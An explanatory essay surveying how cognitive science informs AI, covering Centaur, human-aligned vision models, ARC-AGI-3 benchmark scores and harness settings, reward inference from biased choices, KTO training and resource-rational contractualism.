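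Binz and colleagues' own paper suggests a more modest use for Centaur. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to propose a strategy people might be using. Its answer was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and this strategy had not. They used those cases to build a better model, in which people weigh the number of positive ratings and the best expert's opinion together. The new model was simple enough to understand and predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur.

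This is a good answer to the charge that prediction is useless to psychology. Researchers used Centaur to find choices that were predictable but that the simple model didn't explain, which showed them where that model needed work. But the explanation itself came from the simple model.

### What would make a match informative

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers would need in order to treat a foundation model as an explanation. Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper divides the work into four stages, using the example of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which a person sees a grid of shapes with one missing and works out which shape completes the pattern.

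The first stage is to adapt the experiment without losing what makes it informative. Taylor Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits, so that a row of growing shapes might become 1, 2, 3. Models did about as well as people on these puzzles. The digits arguably keep the relations that a solver must work out but remove the need to see and compare shapes, so a match is evidence about reasoning, not vision.

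The second stage is to state a linking hypothesis, which specifies what in the model corresponds to what researchers measure in people. In studies of reading, a common choice is surprisal:

surprisal of a word = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. The hypothesis that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal has had considerable success, but Shah and colleagues report that larger models don't necessarily predict people's reading times better than smaller ones. So a model can get better at predicting text without giving a better account of how people read. This may be because the model contains more knowledge than any reader has, and so assigns low surprisal to words that slow people down.

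Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can also compare the number of tokens a model writes with the time people take on the same problem. The token count provides something like a response time, which standard language models lack. But a long chain of reasoning doesn't always mean that the problem required it. Some models have settled on an answer before they write any steps.

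In the third stage, researchers compare the model with people, and Shah and colleagues want them to concentrate on the cases where rival theories make different predictions. Suppose two theories make the same prediction on 90 of an experiment's 100 trials and opposite predictions on the other 10. One model matches people on all of the 90 and none of the 10. A second matches them on 80 of the 90 and all of the 10. Both score 90%, but only the second matches people on the trials that can distinguish between the theories.

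The final stage is to compare several models, or versions of one model with parts changed or removed. A single model that matches people shows only that a system of that kind can do so. If a model with limited memory makes the same errors as people, and an otherwise identical model with unlimited memory does not, researchers have some evidence that the limit causes the errors. The comparison should also include simple statistical models and psychologists' existing models, because a large network that does no better than a simple formula adds little.

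Centaur meets some of these demands. Binz and colleagues compared it with established cognitive models, and Shah and colleagues cite it as a model that covers a broad range of findings, which makes it harder to dismiss a match as luck. But it falls short on mechanism. To treat it as a theory of choice, researchers would have to find the internal processes behind its predictions, show that disrupting them changes its choices as a theory predicts, and find evidence that people use similar processes.

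They would also have to look beyond averages. Suppose half the people in an experiment always take a gamble and the other half always refuse it. A model that takes the gamble half the time matches the average but doesn't behave like any of the participants.

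## Do human-like representations and learning improve performance?

Psychologists hope to learn about people from human-like machines. Engineers are interested in them because a system that groups things or learns as people do might need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers have tested this mostly on vision models, whose resemblance to people they can measure with a simple game.

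### Three pictures and a choice

Suppose a researcher shows people pictures of a green lizard, a fern and a dog and asks which is the odd one out. Most would probably pick the fern, which implies they find the lizard and the dog the most similar pair.

A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, so researchers can calculate which choice those numbers imply. They measure how similar two pictures are by multiplying the matching numbers in their lists and adding the results. They then turn the three similarities into probabilities:

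P(this pair is the most alike) = e^(similarity of this pair) / (sum of e^similarity over all three pairs)

The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. A tiny model might give each picture two numbers, one for how green and leafy it looks and one for how much it looks like an animal. The lizard is (1, 1), the fern is (2, 0) and the dog is (0, 1). The similarity of the lizard and the fern is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The last two columns of the table show the effect of halving every picture's first number and multiplying its second by 1.5.

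| Pair | Odd one out | Similarity | Probability | Similarity after the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | Dog | 2 | 67% | 0.5 | 14% |
| Lizard and dog | Fern | 1 | 24% | 2.25 | 78% |
| Fern and dog | Lizard | 0 | 9% | 0 | 8% |

The model chooses the dog at first and the fern by the end. It had the information it needed from the start but gave too much weight to greenness. One measure of representational alignment is the share of triplets, over many triplets, on which a model makes the same choice as people. A model choosing at random would agree a third of the time.

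These scores depend partly on how researchers calculate them. Each layer of a network has its own representation of a picture, and Shah and colleagues warn that choosing a different layer can substantially change which things appear similar.

### Reorganising vision models around human judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that one vision model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Models were usually good at fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. They were much less systematic at capturing relationships such as that between dogs and fish, which look different but are both animals.

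The 2025 *Nature* paper, co-authored by Lampinen, describes a way to correct this using people's judgements, without needing a theory of how they make them.

The researchers started with many odd-one-out choices that people had made across 1,854 kinds of object. They learned how to reweight and mix one strong model's numbers so that its choices matched people's, much like the change in the table. This "teacher" model agreed with people on 61.7% of new triplets. Because people disagree with each other, no model could be expected to score above about 67%.

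Collecting human judgements is expensive, so the researchers used the teacher to produce many more. They had it sort a large set of photographs into groups. For each judgement, they picked two photographs from one group and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each of the three choices. They then fine-tuned other vision models to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for changing the models' connection strengths too much.

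Training on probabilities also teaches a model how uncertain people are. The training minimises a measure of mismatch:

mismatch = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the target probability for each choice, q is the model's, and Σ means the sum over the three choices. If 80% of people picked the fern, 10% the dog and 10% the lizard, the change would reduce the tiny model's mismatch from 0.77 to 0.01. A model that picked the fern with complete certainty would make the most popular choice but would still have a large mismatch.

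To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet.

| What the triplet tests | Agreement before | Agreement after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

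The improvement was largest for broad categories, where the worst model had done little better than guessing. The models could score higher than people because the researchers scored each answer against the majority's, which a model can match more often than a typical person does. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. People took longer over the triplets on which the retrained models were less certain, a relationship that was almost absent before retraining for the broad and fine distinctions.

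The models also performed better at ordinary tasks. When they were given one labelled picture of each category, their accuracy at classifying other pictures rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. One model became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising breeds of pets. All the models improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on a set of natural photographs that are harder for models than for people. They also performed better when the test pictures showed different varieties of a category from those in training.

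This is good evidence that human judgements can make a vision model more useful, because the researchers changed the models and then measured the effect. It is less certain how much of the gain came from the human judgements rather than from learning from a strong teacher. The researchers compared a retrained model with one that lacked the alignment, and where the two disagreed, every participant sided more often with the aligned one. This shows that the human data changed how the model grouped things, but it doesn't show that the data caused each gain in accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that people's judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may vary between cultures, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

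### Why low alignment can also help

More alignment with people may not always be better. The earlier paper *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) predicted a U-shaped relationship, in which models learn best from a few examples when their alignment with people is either high or low, and worst when it is in between.

Their argument treats learning as a conversation. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a lizard than a fern?" The student interprets each answer using its own sense of what is alike. Let ε be the probability that teacher and student disagree about such a question. Information theory gives the amount that each answer can then convey:

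C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. If the two never disagree, each answer conveys one bit. If they disagree 10% of the time, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and at 30%, about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers convey no information. But if the two disagree 90% of the time, the student again needs only about 1.9 times as many, because it can learn to reverse each answer.

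Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity. As they had predicted, models with high or low alignment with people learned better from a few examples than models with intermediate alignment. Tests of robustness showed a similar pattern. On photographs chosen because they fool most models, the five models most aligned with people by one measure averaged 60% accuracy, compared with 10% for the five nearest the average alignment and 31% for the five least aligned.

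The theory explains the right-hand side of the U better than the left. A model that sorted pictures by features unrelated to those people use would agree with people about half the time, which is the theory's worst case. To benefit from low alignment as the theory describes, a model would have to contradict people systematically. A simpler explanation is that some models have learned useful features that people don't use. One family of models had very low alignment but learned well from few examples, which fits either explanation.

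Alignment also accounted for only about 20% of the differences in how well models learned from a single example, and it was a weaker predictor for tasks with handwritten digits than for tasks with everyday objects. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They add that alignment may be the wrong aim for problems such as protein folding, where human judgments of similarity help little and a model should match the laws of physics instead.

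The U shape also implies that making a poorly aligned model somewhat more human-like could reduce its performance before improving it. Muttenthaler and colleagues' models mostly improved, perhaps because retraining made them human-like enough to pass the low point of the curve.

### Better at seeing, worse as models of the visual brain

If human-like representations were best for vision, models should become more human-like as they become more accurate, and for some years they did. In the early 2010s, researchers found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. More accurate networks predicted the neurons' activity better.

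That trend has since reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) raised the problem, and Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal in three datasets. Researchers measure a network's fit to the brain by using its activity to predict how neurons respond to pictures and testing the predictions on recordings they held back. The best networks' fit improved until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, when they explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. After that, fit fell as accuracy rose.

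In a comparison of hundreds of models, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. One of those four, released in 2023, fitted data from monkeys' neurons no better than a small model from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues think accurate models use clues that people don't. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object. The researchers then measured which parts most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in people's markings, and more accurate networks matched them less well. Some networks relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. For example, a model can score well on pictures of a certain fish because they usually show a person holding it, but that clue is missing when the fish is in the sea.

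Despite the reversal, networks can still be trained for both accuracy and human likeness. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects and also to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks fitted the brain recordings better. But designers have to train for human likeness specifically, because pursuing accuracy alone no longer makes networks more human-like.

Linsley and colleagues' finding that making models more accurate doesn't make them more human-like is compatible with Muttenthaler and colleagues' results, which concern the reverse effect. Muttenthaler and colleagues show that making models more human-like can improve their accuracy on some tasks, especially with little data or unfamiliar pictures. The two studies also used different measures of likeness. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's judgements of meaning, which need not follow the activity Linsley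 and colleagues measured in neurons from one part of a monkey's brain.

The reversal is therefore well supported for the models that Linsley and colleagues tested, which date from before 2025 and specialise in recognising images, but less so for today's general-purpose systems. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their odd-one-out test to two general-purpose systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but agreed with people much less than the retrained models did.

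### Practice at combining parts

A system can also resemble people in how it learns. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used metalearning to teach a network compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways.

The network works through a long series of small problems, each in its own invented language. In one problem, "dax" might mean a red circle and "wif" a green circle, while "dax fep" means three red circles. The network has to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. The next problem gives the words new meanings, so memorising what "dax" meant is useless. The network can do well across the series only by learning how to infer meanings from examples and combine them.

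People got about 80% of problems like these right, and the trained network did about as well. It had a standard design with no built-in rules for combining words. But it failed when an answer had to be longer than the ones it had practised producing. A person who understands "three times" can usually apply it to a longer phrase, so the network had learned a narrower ability than people have.

The researchers designed thousands of practice problems that each rewarded the same skill, whereas children learn how to combine words through ordinary conversation. The result therefore doesn't show that people acquire compositionality in the same way.

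### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

A system that has practised a task for years may perform it perfectly and still learn new skills slowly. The AI researcher François Chollet therefore proposed in 2019 judging intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

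To compare learners fairly on this measure, a tester has to control for what the learners already know. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are therefore designed to rely only on "core knowledge", which people are thought to have from early in life, such as the idea that objects hold together, simple counting and basic geometry. They require no knowledge of history or English. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

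*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that AI systems' reasoning on these puzzles was still limited by how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this was causing new forms of contamination. A system can benefit from having seen many similar puzzles even if it never saw the one it is tested on.

In March, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3*, which uses simple video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what would count as winning and plan how to get there. This resembles the way people learn a new Atari game in minutes, which Lake and colleagues admired, but players get no clues from familiar objects such as birds and ice floes.

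People without instructions solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for a level compares an AI system with the second-best of ten first-time players:

score = (person's actions / system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person needs 10 actions to complete a level, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A low total can therefore mean that a system failed most levels, or that it solved many of them using many more actions than the person.

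The formula leaves out parts of Chollet's definition. It counts only actions in the game, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves without losing points. It also doesn't account for what the system learned during training. The benchmark relies on the games being unfamiliar to keep that training from accounting for most of a system's score.

### From under 1% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

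No leading model reached 1% at the March launch, but scores then rose very quickly. The table combines results from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
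| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes the model the state of the game, sends back the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. The standard harness keeps the notes a model saves but discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The settings in the last column keep that reasoning and summarise older material when it becomes too long. OpenAI argued for them in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

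Memory made more difference to Astra than extra thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings and reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score with maximum effort in the standard harness.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. But people playing a game remember what they thought a moment ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning is a poor basis for comparing the model with a person. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why. With a hand-designed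 harness, the model scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the designers had solved the first game themselves and their solution didn't transfer to the second.

Nobody gave Astra a strategy in this way. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So as of September 2026, it is no longer reasonable to say that AI systems can't work out simple unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, at least when efficiency is measured in moves.

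It is less clear how far this ability extends. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so its training could have included similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This weakness looks similar to the 2023 network's, since both did well on combinations close to what they had practiced. However, the Witness results don't show what Anthropic trained on, and they concern Opus 5, not Astra.

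### Another route to similar abilities?

These results support the bitter lesson. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the models behind the rise from 0.37% to 62.7% are general-purpose systems, not programs built around a theory of how children understand objects. If "human-like design" means building in such a theory, the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it isn't necessary.

But the abilities themselves seem to have been necessary, because a system can't do well on ARC-AGI-3 without exploring, working out rules and planning. These abilities are close to what Lake and colleagues meant by model building. Astra reduced the games to short logical rules, and Opus 5 translated them into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Most people don't write equations when they play a puzzle game, so the systems may have reached a similar ability by a rather different process.

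Language models come to a new game with different preparation from people. Much of their training text describes objects, goals and games, while people have whatever evolution gave them and years of childhood play. Astra needs few moves in a new game, but only after training that no person could complete. There is no common unit for measuring the two kinds of preparation, so it is very hard to say whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense.

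In the vision studies, human-like structure helped models that had only one example to learn from or that faced pictures unlike those in training, which suggests it is still worth adding in such cases. This agrees with Griffiths's argument about machines that face human constraints, such as scarce data. Developers with millions of relevant examples have less reason to collect people's judgements. But a developer training a model to recognise a rare disease from a handful of scans might gain a lot from doctors' judgements of which scans look alike, provided that those judgements are a good guide.

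Researchers could learn more about how the systems solve the games by building versions in which objects pass through each other or split in two whenever the player looks away, while keeping the number of rules the same. People would probably need many more moves, because their early knowledge of objects would mislead them. If an AI system also needed more moves, it would be relying on similar assumptions, wherever it had acquired them. If it did equally well on both versions, it would be solving the games in a way that people can't.

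## Do models of human judgement help AI learn what people want?

An AI system that acts for someone has to find out what that person wants. People can't list everything they care about, so researchers often use reward inference, which means trying to work out what someone wants from their choices, given assumptions about how they choose.

Copying a person's choices without inferring what she wants fails when the system has to outperform her or act in situations where nobody has observed her. For example, a program that copied every turn of a driver's commute would have no turn to copy when a road closed. If it had inferred that she wants to arrive by nine, it could find another route.

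### The usual assumption and a slice of cake

Most methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

U(a) is the value of option a to the person, and β is how consistently she chooses higher-value options. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best option. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality. Learning from human feedback usually uses the same idea, treating a preference for one answer over another as noisy evidence that the preferred answer has a higher value.

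Suppose Nadia is offered a slice of cake. Eating it gives her 1.5 units of pleasure now and costs her 2 later, and refusing it gives her 0. She halves future costs when she decides. With β at 1:

true value of the cake = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5

value she acts on = 1.5 − (0.5 × 2) = +0.5

P(she takes it) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) ≈ 62%

Without the bias, she would choose cake about 38% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the bias infers a value of +0.5 from her actual rate of 62% and wrongly concludes that she wants cake. Another year of observations would make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

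If the observer is an AI system that orders her food, it will order cake every time, which leaves her 0.5 worse off each time. A system that copied her choices would order cake 62% of the time, leaving her 0.31 worse off on average. A system whose model of her included the halving and how much she enjoys cake would infer the true value and order none. Inferring a person's rewards with a wrong model of them can therefore serve them worse than copying their choices.

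### Why choices alone can't separate wishes from biases

An AI can't learn both Nadia's values and her biases from her choices without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which records how much she values each thing, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her habits and mistakes. Even if the AI knows π, exactly what she would do in every possible situation, any pair of p and R for which p(R) = π fits the evidence.

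For any set of wishes R, there is a planner that produces Nadia's behaviour π without using R. Everything she does is therefore consistent with every possible set of wishes. The four accounts of Nadia below predict the same behaviour.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Takes the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Cake is worth −0.5 to her | She halves future costs | 62% |
| Cake is worth +0.5 to her | She has no bias | 62% |
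| She doesn't care either way | She follows a habit | 62% |
| Cake is worth +0.5, because she dislikes the taste (−1.5) but it does her good later (+2) | She halves future benefits and tends to pick whatever seems worse | 62% |

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much shorter than a description of π itself. But some absurd pairs are barely longer than that description. In one, she wants nothing and just does π. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

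A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers sway how much people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd accounts. It also gives no way to distinguish a person's wishes from the exact opposite wishes, because reversing both the wishes and the planner, as in the table's last row, leaves the person's behaviour unchanged and the description about as long.

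The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the results hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture. Even without that conjecture, the reversed account is a problem, because an observer that can't rule it out can't tell whether a person wants cake or wants to avoid it.

### Assumptions that help

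People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, which they didn't learn from watching choices, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions".

It helps to assume that people are roughly rational apart from certain named biases. For example, an observer might assume that Nadia may shrink anything that comes later by some fixed factor, but otherwise chooses by the usual formula. It asks her today whether she wants cake tomorrow. The pleasure and the cost are both in the future, so she halves both. The cake then seems worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and she says yes only 44% of the time. Under this assumption, she can lean towards refusing tomorrow's cake only if its cost outweighs its pleasure, so the observer learns that she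 is better off without it. Another observer might assume that her wishes really change overnight, and her choices would not refute that.

Evidence from inside the decision-maker can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. Her call fits two opposite wishes. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will. If Alice is a program, her code may show whether she is relying on her cards or on Bob's confidence, provided the labels in the code mean what they seem to. Doing the same for a human Alice would require knowing what the signals in her brain represent.

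Resource rationality traces biases to limited computing power, much as Griffiths does. It could also suggest which mistakes to expect from people, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Psychology can therefore supply much of the planner, such as how steeply people discount the future. But experiments can't settle whether the system should serve today's Nadia or tomorrow's.

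### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred wishes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can cause large ones. When people choose from a continuous range of actions, it is always possible to construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the inference is wrong by more than half the largest possible error. The example is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

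Their more hopeful result rules such cases out by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the value of chocolate rises, an option that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. Then:

expected (error in inferred wishes)² ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The number c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The error on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch used in the vision-model training, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. Because the left-hand side is squared, cutting the model's error to a quarter halves the upper bound on the error in the wishes.

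Hong and colleagues tested this on simulated people who cared too much about the near future or thought they had more control than they did. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate.

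That supports work on better models of people, though the test was easy. The observer had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the "real" player was a program trained to imitate all ten people together. Hong and colleagues also assume that the right answer can be identified from the choices, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They warn that log-concavity fails even in some simple navigation tasks, and that someone who relied on the guarantee there could unknowingly make a catastrophic inference.

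Some wrong assumptions about people do more harm than others. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming that people are noisily rational did far more harm than the irrationality did. When the observer knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made her wishes easier to infer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when the observer is wrong about which options a person could really consider. A shopper who can't properly assess the cheaper of two packages may buy the flashy one, and a robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. A designer who is unsure which options people had in mind may be able to choose the less harmful error.

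### Building prospect theory into training

Other researchers have put a theory of judgement into the training of language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, start from prospect theory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated how a typical person values gains and losses of money, measured from a reference point:

value of a gain = gain^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × loss^0.88

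Winning $100 is worth about 58 on this scale, and losing $100 is worth about −129. If we ignore the theory's separate account of probability, such a person would refuse a coin toss that might lose her $100 unless she could win about $250.

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, applies this idea to answers that people have marked as good or bad. For each answer:

r = ln(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

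v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad answer

loss = average of (λ − v), where λ is λ_D or λ_U to match the answer

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| r | Takes the place of dollars. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely |
| z₀ | The reference point: how far the model has drifted, on average, from its starting version |
| σ | An S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so that very large gains and losses add little |
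| β | Sets how soon the curve flattens (it is not the β of the choice formula) |
| λ_D, λ_U | The weights of good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) answers |

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Suppose an answer that people marked as good has become four times as likely, so r is 1.39. If z₀ is 0.4 and both β and the weights are 1, then v is 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. If people had marked the same answer as bad, the loss would be 0.73. Crudely changing all its answers also raises z₀, so the model gains little from doing this once z₀ is subtracted.

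KTO needs only a thumbs up or down on each answer. These ratings are much easier to collect than the comparisons between pairs of answers needed for direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual alternative. KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. To find out which parts of KTO mattered, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed them one at a time and tested the resulting models on school mathematics and hard reasoning tasks.

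| Training method | Mathematics | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of the curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with bad answers weighted twice as heavily as good ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The reference point and the curve both help. Loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, worsens results on these tests, and the standard version leaves it out by setting the weights for good and bad answers to 1. When there are equal numbers of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, though they suggest that weighting bad answers more heavily may suit tasks such as preventing abusive output.

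The curve may also help because it makes training largely ignore answers whose probability has moved very far in the wrong direction, and such answers may well be mislabelled. That benefit has little to do with psychology. KTO's results show that the formula is useful, but they are weak evidence that people judge a chatbot's answers as they judge gambles. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts the formula to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

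KTO also doesn't try to infer what a person wants beyond the label they give. If Nadia gives a thumbs up whenever an assistant suggests cake, the assistant will learn to suggest cake. When people disagree, KTO with equal weights pushes the model towards the answer the majority prefers, whereas DPO can sometimes favour the minority's answer. Favouring the majority's answer helps if the minority clicked the wrong button, but not if they wanted something else.

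### Learning one person's rules

A model of people in general may fit nobody in particular. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn the rules that one person uses to choose between two kidney patients. In their model, she first edits each fact about a patient, for instance by treating "number of dependents" as simply none or some. She then combines the edited facts:

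score of a patient = h₁(dependents) + h₂(years of life gained) + …

P(she chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

This is the usual choice formula with more detail about where values come from. Each h is an editing rule learned from her choices. If every h is a straight line, the result is the ordinary points formula. But an h can also jump at a cut-off or flatten out, and one fact can change how she edits another. Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few conditions. For example, the order of the two patients shouldn't matter, and her choices between A and B and between B and C should determine her choice between A and C.

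They first tested the method on simulated people whose rules they knew. One simulated person gave a point each to the patient who would gain more years of life, anyone with dependents and anyone who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The model recovered the jump at six years, which a points formula smoothed into a slope. They then tested the method on real choices by 15 people in one study and 40 in another.

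| Average accuracy on new choices | Simulated people | 15 participants | 40 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rules | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Points formula | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 83% | 79% |

In the model of one participant's judgements, a patient's first dependent counted far more than a second, past crimes hardly counted, and years gained counted only when the patient had no dependents. A physician could read that description and say whether it was right, which is valuable if people want familiar reasoning when the stakes are high, as the survey by Keswani and colleagues suggests.

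For real people, however, the editing rules predicted choices no better than the points formula, or only slightly better. The two models describe the same person's reasoning differently, and her choices can't show which description is right. The case for the editing rules therefore rests on the simulations and on interviews in which people described using cut-offs. Participants haven't yet checked the models of their own reasoning. Cousins and colleagues also acknowledge that their conditions describe an ideal decision-maker and that real people sometimes break them. It is therefore unclear whether the model describes how people decide or how they would like to decide.

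### Approximating a fair agreement

Nadia's cake mainly affects Nadia, but a kidney that goes to one patient can't go to another. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning leaves open whose wishes to learn and how to combine them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine and colleagues, 2025) proposes an answer from moral philosophy. Contractualism holds that the right principles are those that people with different values would agree to through a fair process, so that no party simply imposes its view on the rest.

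Nobody can negotiate every decision, so Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems use less demanding methods to approximate the agreement a negotiation would reach, trading accuracy against effort. Griffiths described this kind of trade-off for puzzles such as the Rubik's cube, and the proposal applies it to moral questions.

Suppose an assistant that manages a hospital scanner must decide whether to move one patient's appointment to make room for another's. It can follow the booking rule, which takes no effort but departs from what the patients would fairly agree to in 10% of cases. It can work out what they would probably accept, which takes 1 unit of effort and is wrong in 3% of cases. Or it can ask everyone, which takes 20 units and is never wrong. The table gives the sum of expected harm (harm × chance of error) and effort for these invented figures.

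| Harm if the decision is wrong | Follow the rule | Work out what they would accept | Ask everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31 | 20 |

The best method changes as the stakes rise. The proposal's use of cognitive science is unusual because it treats people's moral shortcuts as good engineering, not only as errors to correct.

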